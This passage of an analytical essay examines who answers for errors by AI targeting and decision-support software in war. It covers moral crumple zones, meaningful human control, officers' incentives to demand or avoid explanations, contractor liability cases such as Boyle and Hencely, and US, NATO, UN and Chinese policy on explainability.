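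When a sergeant murders a prisoner, a court can punish the sergeant for the murder and the commander for poor supervision. The prospect of a trial also gives sergeants a reason to take care. Software cannot be tried, so responsibility for its errors cannot be divided between it and the commander. A commander who must answer for those errors in full carries both the supervisor's share and the subordinate's.

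Sparrow thinks child soldiers make a better comparison. They act for themselves, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, but the children are too young to punish fairly. Champagne and Tonkens reply that parents do answer for their children. However, parents have years to bring up a child, while a battalion commander receives the software already finished.

Part of the analogy still holds. Commanders can fairly be held responsible for a mind they cannot read, as long as they have other good ways of finding out when to trust it. They have such ways with sergeants because armies have spent centuries developing them.

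### The moral crumple zone

All three replies apply better to people with power over the system than to the person using it, but after an accident the user is often the easiest person to find. The best-known term for this problem comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the human takes the damage and the technology's reputation is protected.

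Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away from the reactor. A second valve, which should have let backup water in, had been left shut after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

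Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish acknowledges that the operators made it worse, but they acted on wrong information from a badly designed control room. The plant's managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogging pipe and told workers to cut corners on valve tests. A presidential commission recommended better control rooms but still wrote that human failures had turned a minor incident into a major accident.

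In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson imagines a future version of the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles. It has to hit 1,000 incoming targets within five seconds, and it fires only while a sailor holds down a button. The sailor formally approves every shot but, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, has no time to think. Simpson argues that holding the sailor liable for a mistake would be "exploitative", because nobody could make an informed decision in that time, and that the arrangement would conveniently spare the military from taking responsibility as an organisation.

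An operator may become a crumple zone, taking the blame for a system's error, but this is not inevitable. Nobody was blamed after the Kabul strike, which is the outcome that worried Sparrow. If targeting software made an unexplained error, the operator might be scapegoated or nobody might answer for it, and in either case the victims' families would not learn why the building was hit.

### Tracking and tracing

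If human presence is not enough, we need an account of what would be. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer an account of meaningful human control, the standard that diplomats have argued over. They adapt it from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action if it comes from their own capacity to recognise and respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for a machine.

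Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. In the garage example, the most important fact is whether the building is in military use. The software was tracking that fact to some extent if fresh imagery of commuters boarding buses would have lowered the score, but not if a five-week-old phone sighting would have kept it at 91.

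The *tracing* condition requires that people can follow an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. A log that ends at the lieutenant's user name does not satisfy it. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, summarise the condition as traceability to a human who understood the system's capabilities. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise argue that people lack meaningful control if they are not in a position to understand what the system can do, however much they can influence events.

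Tracing could fail in the garage case, even though a human was responsible for every step, because neither the lieutenant nor an engineer at the vendor understood what the whole arrangement would do. The lieutenant knew the street and the rules of engagement but didn't know that an old phone record could dominate the score. The engineer may have known that without knowing that the unit was approving targets on the score alone.

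One person anywhere in the chain can satisfy the condition. An engineer who understood both the model and its use would be enough, even if the lieutenant understood nothing. The system would then be under meaningful human control, but the lieutenant would be the wrong person to blame. It is fair to blame an officer only if that officer personally understands the model and its use.

There is no agreement on how deep that understanding must go. Liu and Xu (2025) say in *Human-controllable AI* that humans must understand how a system makes its decisions. Knowing what a system can do is a much lighter requirement. A driver, for example, can know that the brakes are weak on wet roads without knowing how they work.

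### Advice that nobody would have thought of

Simpson's chapter presents the most serious challenge to any demand for understanding. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match of the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. AlphaGo estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance that a human would have played it. Fan Hui, a European champion who was judging the match, recalled thinking it was a bad move, but it proved decisive.

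Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and expects the same of software that advises commanders. Much of the software's military value will come from plans that no staff officer would have proposed. If commanders could have worked out a plan themselves, the software added little, and the enemy might have worked it out too. So the most valuable advice will tend to be the hardest for commanders to assess.

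Simpson gives the example of software that recommends sending a tank into a town where any manual would call for infantry. The commander can rely on the ordinary principles of the profession, which count against the plan, or on the software's general record. Judging that record is mainly the job of the offices that tested and approved the system. Simpson concludes that a commander who follows their guidance in using the software is not to blame if the plan fails. The same is true when the advice is unsurprising, and the commander also loses the credit for victories.

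Simpson thus accepts something like step 5 and rejects premise 6. In his view, someone is always responsible for authorising the system, but there may be deaths for which nobody deserves blame, and using the system can still be permissible. For autonomous weapons, he adds the strict condition that the risk to civilians be lower than it would be without them and as low as the technology allows. He also argues that commanders may not insist on an explanation before following a system's advice. Patients can refuse a treatment that nobody can explain because they are risking their own health, but a commander who rejects better advice for the same reason is risking the lives of soldiers and civilians.

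Simpson's argument is strong, but advice can be unpredictable and still be understandable. Fan Hui would not have played AlphaGo's move 37, yet afterwards he could describe how it connected the stones already on the board. In Simpson's tank example, he suggests that the software might have detected few enemy infantry in the town and calculated that a tank could get through in time to dislodge defenders digging in near a vital bridge. That reason fits in one sentence, and a commander who read it could send a drone to look for infantry. It is hidden in this example only because nobody has displayed it. Some plans may have merits that no short explanation can convey, and Simpson's problem remains for those.

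A track record is also harder to establish in war than in Go. AlphaGo played itself thousands of times under fixed rules, and each game had a winner. Simpson acknowledges that exercises cannot reproduce a real enemy, who adapts, and that nobody can find out afterwards how a rejected plan would have turned out. The duty to follow the software applies only if the military knows that the software's advice is better, which it often will not.

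A surprising plan may be brilliant, but targeting depends on factual claims that people can check by other means. If a system unexpectedly identifies a bus garage as a rocket store, it is either right or wrong. The claim might be a valuable lead that no analyst would have found, which is a good reason to point a camera at the building, but the surprise doesn't justify bombing it.

### How much understanding, and of what

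An officer can fairly answer for an opaque system only if they understand whatever bears on their own decision, but they do not need to follow the calculations inside the model.

The lieutenant needs to know the evidence behind this particular score, and the commander who authorises the tool needs to know where its errors tend to occur. Both also need the authority to act on what they know. For the lieutenant, that includes enough time to check a target and permission to send it back without penalty.

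A good test record can justify the commander's decision to adopt a tool, but test results alone are not enough for the lieutenant to answer for it. Matthias is too dismissive of such results when he remarks that even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, this does not rule out errors and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility.

Officers can fairly be blamed if they lack this understanding because they never asked. If they asked and nobody could tell them, or if the pace made asking pointless, most of the blame belongs to those who fielded the tool and set the pace.

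Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four, and distinguish a gap in culpability from a gap in moral accountability. An officer who used well-tested software exactly as instructed may deserve no blame for the deaths of the nine mechanics, but may still be unable to explain them except by citing the number on the screen. Explaining the deaths takes more understanding than being fairly cleared of blame does.

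## How personal liability changes what militaries ask for and vendors build

If officers need that much understanding to answer properly for a strike, those who expect an inquiry have a reason to want it beforehand. Whether this incentive affects the software depends on how else officers can protect themselves, and on whether their wishes reach the people who buy and design it.

### The case for the incentive

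Some officers expect commanders to be blamed. *Developing Leaders of Character for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Kuennen, 2023) describes a workshop in Texas where cadets, students, philosophers and airmen discussed a case in which a target-identification tool had contributed to civilian deaths. They debated for half an hour whether the analyst, the developers, the leaders who adopted the tool or the operator was most responsible. Then a young Security Forces officer answered, as if it were obvious, "The commander." Kuennen largely agrees, because AI spreads responsibility over many people while the commander keeps final authority over its use.

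A commander who is personally liable for decisions made with targeting software should ask what it gets wrong before accepting it, just as pilots check the maintenance record before they accept an aircraft. The commander should also complain if the screen shows only a number without an explanation. If enough commanders complain, the next contract should require explanations, and vendors who want the contract will provide them.

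A 2025 episode shows roughly how this could work. The US Army was testing a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), software that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". He objected that the Army could not see what users were doing and that the system kept no log of their actions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). The lead contractor, Anduril, replied that it had already dealt with the problems. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, told critics that the company had turned on existing software features that "were not part of that initial prototype", according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025).

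Chiulli's concern was security, and nothing in the reporting suggests that Chiulli feared personal blame. Still, as an official who had to approve the system, Chiulli asked for something close to traceability, and the vendor says it responded within weeks. Chiulli could also withhold approval, which few operators can do.

### A model of the officer's choice

A simple model illustrates when an officer would want explanations. Let *q* be the chance that an approved target is wrong, *e* the chance that an inquiry excuses the officer after an error, and *S* the sanction if it does not. The officer's expected penalty for each approval is *q*(1 − *e*)*S*.

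| System | Error rate *q* | Chance of excuse *e* | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, where ignorance usually excuses | 10% | 0.8 | 0.020*S* |
| Explained | 4% | 0.2 | 0.032*S* |
| Opaque, where ignorance rarely excuses | 10% | 0.2 | 0.080*S* |

The system with explanations has a lower error rate because they help the officer catch mistakes, but they also remove the excuse that nobody could have known about a mistake.

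Over 100 approvals, the opaque system leads to 10 wrong strikes and, if ignorance usually excuses, an average of 2 punishments. The explained system leads to 4 wrong strikes and an average of 3.2 punishments. An officer who cares only about punishment will prefer the opaque system, even though it causes six more wrong strikes. If ignorance rarely excuses, the opaque system brings an average of 8 punishments and the officer prefers the explained one. With these error rates, the officer prefers the opaque system only if inquiries excuse its users more than 68 per cent of the time.

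The size of the sanction does not affect this choice. Doubling *S* doubles the penalty for both systems, so the same one remains better. A legislature that wants officers to demand explanations would do more by weakening the defence "I could not have known" than by lengthening sentences.

Most officers also care about the people they might kill by mistake. Suppose a wrong strike causes the officer remorse *M*, whatever the inquiry decides. Where inquiries usually excuse ignorance, the officer's expected loss is now 0.02*S* + 0.10*M* with the opaque system and 0.032*S* + 0.04*M* with the explained one, so the officer prefers explanations if *M* is more than a fifth of *S*. Many people would meet that condition. However, a higher *S* raises that threshold, so harsher punishment can push a conscientious officer towards the opaque system. Kuennen wants the armed forces to teach officers how AI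 works and train them to feel responsible for how their teams use it. In this model, such training would raise *M*, which favours explanations whatever the inquiry is likely to excuse.

Explanations also take time to read, so the officer falls behind or neglects other work. Call this burden *c* for each target. If ignorance usually excuses the officer, the burden is one more reason to prefer the opaque system. If ignorance rarely excuses the officer, and leaving remorse aside, the explained system is still better for the officer as long as *c* is below 0.048*S*, so the size of the sanction does matter here. If losing a command counts as 1,000, the limit is 48, and an explanation with a burden of 10 is worth reading. If the worst outcome is a reprimand that counts as 100, the limit falls to 4.8 and the officer will skip the explanation. The limit is also 4.8 if the sanction is 1,000 but the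 military investigates only one wrong strike in ten.

Nobody has measured *e* for AI-assisted targeting. The different outcomes after Kunduz and Kabul suggest it varies a great deal with how the error happened.

### Not wanting to know

The model assumes that people will turn down useful information if having it could count against them. The best experimental evidence on AI explanations comes from lending. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers and allocated a real $10,000 loan. An AI had rated one unemployed borrower low risk and another high risk. Participants could choose to see the rating, and many could also choose to see how the AI had reached it.

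The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* found that about 80 per cent of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45 per cent chose to see the explanations. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than others to look at the rating and less likely to look at the explanation, especially if they knew the explanation might involve race or gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants with neutral pay. This difference almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones, so they were not skipping explanations just to avoid extra reading.

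Participants who saw explanations showing that the AI had marked down non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override its recommendation, which is presumably why others avoided the explanations. An officer under pressure to approve targets quickly has a similar reason to avoid an explanation, because it might require a delay. The comparison is imperfect because an officer may risk a career, while Chan's participants risked a smaller bonus and an uneasy conscience.

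Another experiment by Chan found that people undervalue explanations even when they have nothing to hide. Participants considered a loan that an AI had rated high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment, and stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years on a full-time professional course. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the rating, the rating was probably wrong. But the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6 per cent, and it rose (by 23.7 per cent) only when the experimenters took them through this reasoning.

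The same mistake would be serious in a targeting cell. A lieutenant who knows that buses park on the street at night would benefit most from learning that the score depends on heavy vehicles at night. Chan's result suggests that the lieutenant may already feel well enough informed and not ask for an explanation.

### Other ways to stay out of trouble

Officers can reduce their risk of blame by demanding an explanation. They can also refuse to use the AI tool, create paperwork to protect themselves, pass the approval to someone else or avoid learning about the tool's faults. There are few documented military examples of any of these.

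The closest example of refusal involves the Patriot air-defence system. In March and April 2003, Patriot batteries in automatic mode shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. After the second loss, the batteries were ordered to switch to manual mode. War on the Rocks' *The Devil You Know* credits the change with ending the friendly-fire incidents, but adds that the switch might have been impossible against a stronger enemy. The institution made this decision after deaths on its own side, so it does not show that individual officers stopped using a tool because they feared punishment.

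Doctors sometimes order unnecessary tests to protect themselves against lawsuits, and officers in a targeting cell could develop a similar habit. An officer might attach the software's printed reason to every target folder and tick a box marked "evidence reviewed" without reading the reason or the evidence. No public account shows this happening with AI-nominated targets. If it did, the military might buy an explanation feature and use it mainly to produce paperwork.

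It is harder to tell when officers pass approvals up or down to avoid responsibility, because armies also do this for good reasons, such as when a strike is likely to harm many civilians. There is no documented case of an officer sending an AI target nomination to a superior, or leaving one to a subordinate, just to avoid answering for it.

Avoiding knowledge would leave the least evidence of all, because an officer who decides not to open an explanation has no reason to record that decision. The missing logs in the first NGC2 prototype would have protected careless users from scrutiny, but nobody has alleged that the Army or Anduril left them out for that purpose. For now, the argument that officers would rather not know is based on the structure of the law and on civilian experiments.

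### Who decides what the software must do

Even if officers want explanations, most of them do not write contracts. In January 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy memo that includes criteria for buying AI (Department of War, 2026). A vendor's ability to deliver its newest models within 30 days of public release is to be "a primary procurement criterion". Another is a set of benchmarks for "model objectivity". The published memo has no criterion for explaining an output to its user.

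The strategy makes people personally accountable for speed. Each of its seven leading projects has a "single accountable" leader, who must show progress every month, and the department tracks how fast each project deploys its tools. Officials are to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Under these rules, a project leader is more likely to get into trouble for delivering an explanation feature late than for leaving it out. Personal accountability can therefore influence design and still produce opaque systems, depending on what people are accountable for.

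Some of the department's measures could also discourage explanations. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it affects the mission. A good explanation takes time to read and sometimes leads an operator to reject a nomination, so a tool that provides explanations may look less productive than one that collects quick approvals. The memo also lists authorisations to operate, testing and certification among the policies that inhibit rapid fielding. Chiulli used an authorisation process to object to the missing logs. A new "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not in a statute.

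In June 2026, the White House issued two directives that Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes as a more cautious approach, although both still seek faster AI adoption.

Users have some direct influence. In the NGC2 programme, commanders and soldiers from two divisions try out the software in exercises, and the companies revise it as they go in response to feedback, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. An officer could ask for a clearer screen and might get it within weeks. But the exercises also influence what users ask for, because everyone can see a delay, while a wrong target may be only a mark on a map. Anduril advertised one live-fire test by contrasting a crew "struggling with delays" with another that used its software and fired in seconds.

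Someone also has to turn a soldier's complaint into a specification. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, call the people who do this integrators. They connect developers, who may know little about war, with users, who may know little about AI. The paper concerns software that advises governments on whether to go to war. Users of such software often cannot specify what they want beyond good advice. An officer who asks for software that "explains itself" has much the same difficulty, because a developer could respond with a diagram of the network when an operator needs the sensor readings and their dates. Müller and colleagues observe that after a failure, people tend to blame design faults or user error and overlook the integrators. Integrators may therefore feel little pressure to specify a useful explanation, although they are best placed to do so. Their task also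 grows with the system. NGC2 brought together more than 40 applications by August 2026, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), so an officer may have to find out which one produced a doubtful result before asking anyone to explain it.

### What vendors keep secret

Vendors have commercial reasons to keep their models secret. If the military can study a model only through the supplier's documents and a restricted interface, its operators may be unable to reconstruct why the model produced or withheld an output. Wei and Shu (2026) call this problem "audit asymmetry" in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. The state is still legally responsible for what its forces do. Wei and Shu's argument is conceptual, with no experiments, and they keep parts of their own proposed design secret for commercial reasons.

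They also warn that a supplier's update can change a model's pattern of errors, and that a military without the right to keep or restore an older version has to accept the change. The Department of War's 30-day target makes this more serious. If testers take four months to find that a model confuses workshops with depots, the unit may by then be using a later model with different weaknesses, leaving the commander to rely on knowledge of the old one.

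Wei and Shu propose that the state own the software around the model, including the part that records which version ran, what users asked it and where people intervened. This would improve traceability without requiring the vendor to reveal how the model works, but it would not improve explainability.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle to on-screen explanations. A vendor can tell an operator that a score depends mostly on an old phone record without revealing its code or training data. But outsiders then have to trust the vendor that the stated reason matches what the model computed.

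Congress has been reluctant to force disclosure even for ordinary equipment. Lawmakers considered requiring contractors to give the military the technical data it needs to do its own repairs. The compromise in the defence law for 2026, summarised by the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), instead tells the department to build a digital inventory of such data. Although the dispute was about repairs, a military that cannot always obtain a repair manual is poorly placed to demand details of how a model works.

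### When contractors can be sued

A company that makes a dangerous ladder can expect lawsuits, which gives it a reason to design safer ones. US law weakens this pressure for military equipment. The Feres doctrine, from a 1950 Supreme Court case, bars active-duty troops from suing the federal government over injuries arising from their service. Feres does not directly protect contractors, but they have a separate defence under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp*.

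In that case a Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a training crash. The pilot's father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required it to open outwards. An appeals court had tried to settle such disputes by extending Feres. The Supreme Court found that this would protect contractors too much in some cases and too little in others, and set three conditions instead. A contractor escapes liability for a design defect under state law if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers it knew about and the government did not.

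For targeting software, the strength of a vendor's defence depends heavily on what the contract specifies about explanations. If the Army approved a detailed design in which the screen shows only a score, a vendor that built it as ordered has a good defence. If the contract doesn't address explanations, the defence is much weaker. The court gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. State law can still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature. The defence is also generally unavailable for stock products, which could matter for a department that wants commercial models within 30 days of their release.

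The duty to warn gives vendors a reason to disclose the faults they know about in a system. However, a vendor that has never tested its software on bus garages has no such faults to disclose and, like the officer in the model, may be safer not finding out about them.

The mechanics' families would also face a precedent that protects weapons manufacturers from suits over combat. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, equipped with the computerised Aegis air-defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and the companies that built Aegis, alleging design defects. The Ninth Circuit (1992), a federal appeals court, rejected both claims. Congress had kept the government immune from suits over combat, and the court held that this immunity also barred the claims against the manufacturers. The judges accepted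 that the threat of liability makes people more careful, but concluded that Congress did not want that effect on troops in combat.

On 22 April 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed the protection that contractors have from lawsuits over their conduct in war zones. A suicide bomber who worked for the contractor Fluor's operation at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan had built his bomb on the base, and the Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him. The blast permanently disabled a soldier, Winston Hencely, who sued the company. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Court voted six to three to let the suit continue because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct at issue. Under the ruling, a wartime setting does not protect a contractor unless its conduct can fairly be treated as the military's own decision.

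The ruling concerned the supervision of workers, so it does not settle suits over targeting software, but it makes the broad reasoning in the Aegis case harder to defend. A vendor that left out an explanation feature its contract required would find it especially hard to claim that the military had made the decision.

The law firm newsletter *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors* finds that contractors in these cases are protected from liability when they follow the government's directions and exposed to it when they use their own discretion. This principle gives force to a written requirement for explanations, but it also encourages a vendor to have the military approve every detail of a screen without explanations. A vendor that adds an explanation on its own initiative risks liability if the explanation misleads an operator, because the government did not direct the vendor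 to add it.

Companies can also respond to the threat of lawsuits without changing their designs. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that contractors would reconsider how they handle risk and price contracts. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in Hencely, noted that under South Carolina law Fluor might have to pay all the damages even if the military was partly at fault, since nobody can sue the military. A software vendor in that position would want proof that the operator had made the mistake. Detailed logs would help, as would a line on every screen telling the operator to verify the target independently. Such a line makes it easier to blame the operator and costs far less than a working explanation.

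A lawsuit may reveal little even when courts allow it. The Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts' *Has the law of products liability kept up* (2025), written before Hencely, notes that confidentiality and the need for testimony from government staff often leave injured people with too little information to identify what went wrong or which company was responsible. Alito objected to the Hencely suit partly because it could expose sensitive documents and bring commanders in for questioning. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains that Congress could restore contractors' protection by statute, as it has done for atomic weapons testing, or narrow it further.

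### Slowing the machine down

Even if a vendor is willing to provide explanations, a careful officer may not have time to read them. In 2019 two US Navy officers, Connor McLemore and Charles Clark, proposed in War on the Rocks that commanders choose openly between speed and understanding. They call a system "restrained AI" if people have deliberately slowed it so that its actions are understandable, and "unrestrained AI" if it may act too fast for anyone to follow. The commander of a carrier group could unrestrain the ships' close-range defences in a crisis, accepting a higher risk of hitting friendly forces, and restrain them again once the danger had passed.

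This would help with accountability, because the order to unrestrain a system would come from an identifiable person at a known time. An inquiry could then examine whether the threat justified the order. McLemore and Clark would also make trained military operators, rather than vendors, responsible for certifying what a system may do. They acknowledge the main objection, which is that a force using restrained AI may be in danger against an enemy that does not restrain its own.

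Slowing a system makes it easier to understand only if its speed was what made it hard to follow. A crew that knows the rules its air-defence system uses to track missiles may be able to follow it at a tenth of the pace. Slowing an opaque neural network does not help, because looking longer at an output such as a score of 91 gives the operator no more information.

For software that recommends targets, the equivalent of restraint is a limit on how many nominations each person must review. If the software produces 1,000 nominations a day and an operator needs six minutes to read and question each explanation, the review takes 100 hours of work a day. That requires 12 to 13 operators on eight-hour shifts, not counting follow-up on doubtful cases. A large headquarters could probably find that many people. Adding staff often gives a headquarters more time to review planned strikes on buildings,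 though it cannot do so for a ship under missile attack. However, the officer who will answer for the approvals may have no say over how many people work the shift.

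## What official rules require of the design

Officers who cannot write contracts or set the pace of a shift still gain if a rule binds the people who can. Since 2019, diplomats, defence ministries and members of Congress have written principles, policies and bills that join human responsibility to demands on how engineers build military AI. The demands fall into four kinds:

- *Explain to the user:* the operator or commander can see why the software produced an output while there is still time to reject it.
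- *Record for the investigator:* documents and logs let someone reconstruct the decision afterwards.
- *Test before use:* testers measure how well the system works, ideally in realistic conditions.
- *Allow intervention:* a person can stop the system, override it or switch it off.

A vendor can meet the last three demands in full with software that shows the lieutenant in the bus garage case only "91".

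### The American principles and the weapons directive

In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI, under which it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the "responsible" principle, personnel should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. Under the "traceable" principle, "relevant personnel" should have "an appropriate understanding of the technology", and methods, data sources and documentation should be "transparent and auditable".

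The advisory board's draft of the principles had "technical experts" where the final version has "relevant personnel". The change lets the principle cover operators and commanders, but a programme office could still comply by ensuring its own engineers understand the model. The principle also concerns the technology in general, and an officer could know how such models are trained without knowing why this one picked out a garage.

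The department was funding research on that harder problem at the time through DARPA, its research agency. In DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, about a dozen teams built systems that gave reasons for their outputs and tested them with users. The programme produced new methods, user studies and an open-source toolkit, and helped make explainable AI a large academic field. Its managers concluded in a 2021 retrospective that no single kind of explanation suits every user and task. The programme set no standard that vendors had to meet, because DARPA funds research and other offices decide what a purchased system must do. Whether the methods give an operator true reasons is a separate technical question.

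Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, has more force because officials must apply it before a weapon goes into service. The 2023 version requires a design that lets commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that this judgment does not require manual control, since a person can exercise it by assessing the area and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

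The directive also requires the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators" and to give clear feedback on the system's status. The technologies and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Both requirements are weaker than they sound. A screen that shows "91" above two buttons is readily understandable as an interface. "Explainable by" requires only that somebody on the staff be able to explain the system, even if nobody explains anything to the lieutenant.

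The directive also applies only to weapon systems, and software that only nominates targets may not count as one. Weapons that engage only targets a person has selected are covered, but they are generally exempt from the review by senior officials that autonomous weapons must pass. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that the boundary is in dispute. The best-known American rule therefore applies least to decision support, the most common military use of AI.

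### NATO, the United Nations and China

NATO is unusual in making explainability a principle in its own right. Its 2021 AI strategy lists "explainability and traceability" among six principles, separately from "responsibility and accountability". The definition requires only that AI applications be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures, and through checks by NATO or its members. These are mostly ways for an institution to examine a system, and an officer at a console cannot carry out a validation review.

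The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, uses similar language. It calls for methods, data and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by" relevant defence personnel. For the people who use or approve the systems, it relies on training, which should teach them enough about the systems' capabilities and limits to make judgements in context and to reduce automation bias. This training can cover where the software tends to go wrong, but not why it gave a particular score.

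*Responsible by Design* is the 2025 report of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body that the Dutch government set up. The commission wants states to build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start and apply them throughout its life, with people remaining responsible for what the system does. Of the international texts, this report comes closest to the claim that officers' fear of blame leads to good design, but the commission treats good design as something states must require rather than as a result of that fear.

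United Nations texts cover design in less detail. In 2019 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven guiding principles for autonomous weapons. One is that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and another calls for "a responsible chain of human command and control". The principles also recommend risk assessment during design and testing, but none requires a system to give reasons. A General Assembly resolution of December 2024 affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle, and left the technical means to governments.

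China's fullest public statement on military AI is a position paper from December 2021. In it, China calls on states to make AI safer, more reliable and more controllable, to improve their ability to assess its safety, and to keep weapons "under human control", with people able to suspend them at any time. The paper does not call for explanations to users. China's broader Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 urges developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, so China was probably aware of the idea when it omitted it from the military paper. The position paper also reveals little about what Chinese officers see on their screens.

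### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

The American vocabulary moved closer to China's on 5 June 2026, when President Trump signed one of the two directives that Klare saw as a more cautious turn in policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Its definitions are worth having in plain terms:

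- *Reliable:* the system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- *Robust:* it keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use.
- *Steerable:* people can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives.
- *Controllable:* people can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action.

None of these properties is explainability, and the word does not appear in the public text. Suppose the garage software passes its tests and performs equally well in a new city, engineers can retrain it to put less weight on old phone records, and the unit can switch it off. The software would meet all four definitions, but the lieutenant still wouldn't know why it scored the garage at 91.

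Only some corrective actions require knowing what went wrong. A unit that finds it has bombed a garage can suspend the software straight away, but it needs to know about the phone record to fix the cause. The definition of controllability covers both responses but doesn't require the second. A stronger defence of the memorandum, close to Simpson's view, is that performance protects civilians better than explanations do. That argument is more useful to the commander who adopts the software than to the operator who has to decide about one building.

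The memorandum's accountability clause is narrower than the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) suggests when it presents accountability as "a central pillar" of AI adoption. The clause keeps commanders "responsible and accountable", but the obligations it lists concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, and Americans' privacy and civil liberties. It does not cover the mechanics in the garage, who have to rely on a more general requirement, elsewhere in the text, that AI operate in accordance with applicable law.

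Other provisions could help officers indirectly. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable a system that troops depend on or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This partly addresses Wei and Shu's worry about vendors' updates, but the approval would come from the government rather than the commander, and someone would still have to tell the unit. The memorandum also orders standard testing methods and a training curriculum on what AI can and cannot do. Its list of technologies that agencies should prioritise in research includes the same four properties and again leaves out explainability.

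The defence secretary was to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. An unpublished revision may exist. Since fiscal 2024, Congress has required the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, according to Basumallik and colleagues, so legislators could learn of a revision before the public does. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, which might contain stricter or looser requirements than the public text.

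### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The missing directive matters more because the Pentagon's revised joint targeting doctrine depends on guidance of that kind. The Pentagon approved the revision in April 2026 without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on the future of targeting. According to the chapter, targeting will move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and fast wars and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

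The doctrine also warns that forces must avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, and for following the law of war, whatever tool they use. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply any.

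The commander's responsibility stays the same even as the human role shrinks from starting an action to monitoring one. A person who only monitors needs more help from the software, because the reasoning has already happened by the time they see the result. An officer who monitors target nominations instead of making them has not had to assemble the evidence, and so must get it from the software in whatever time is left.

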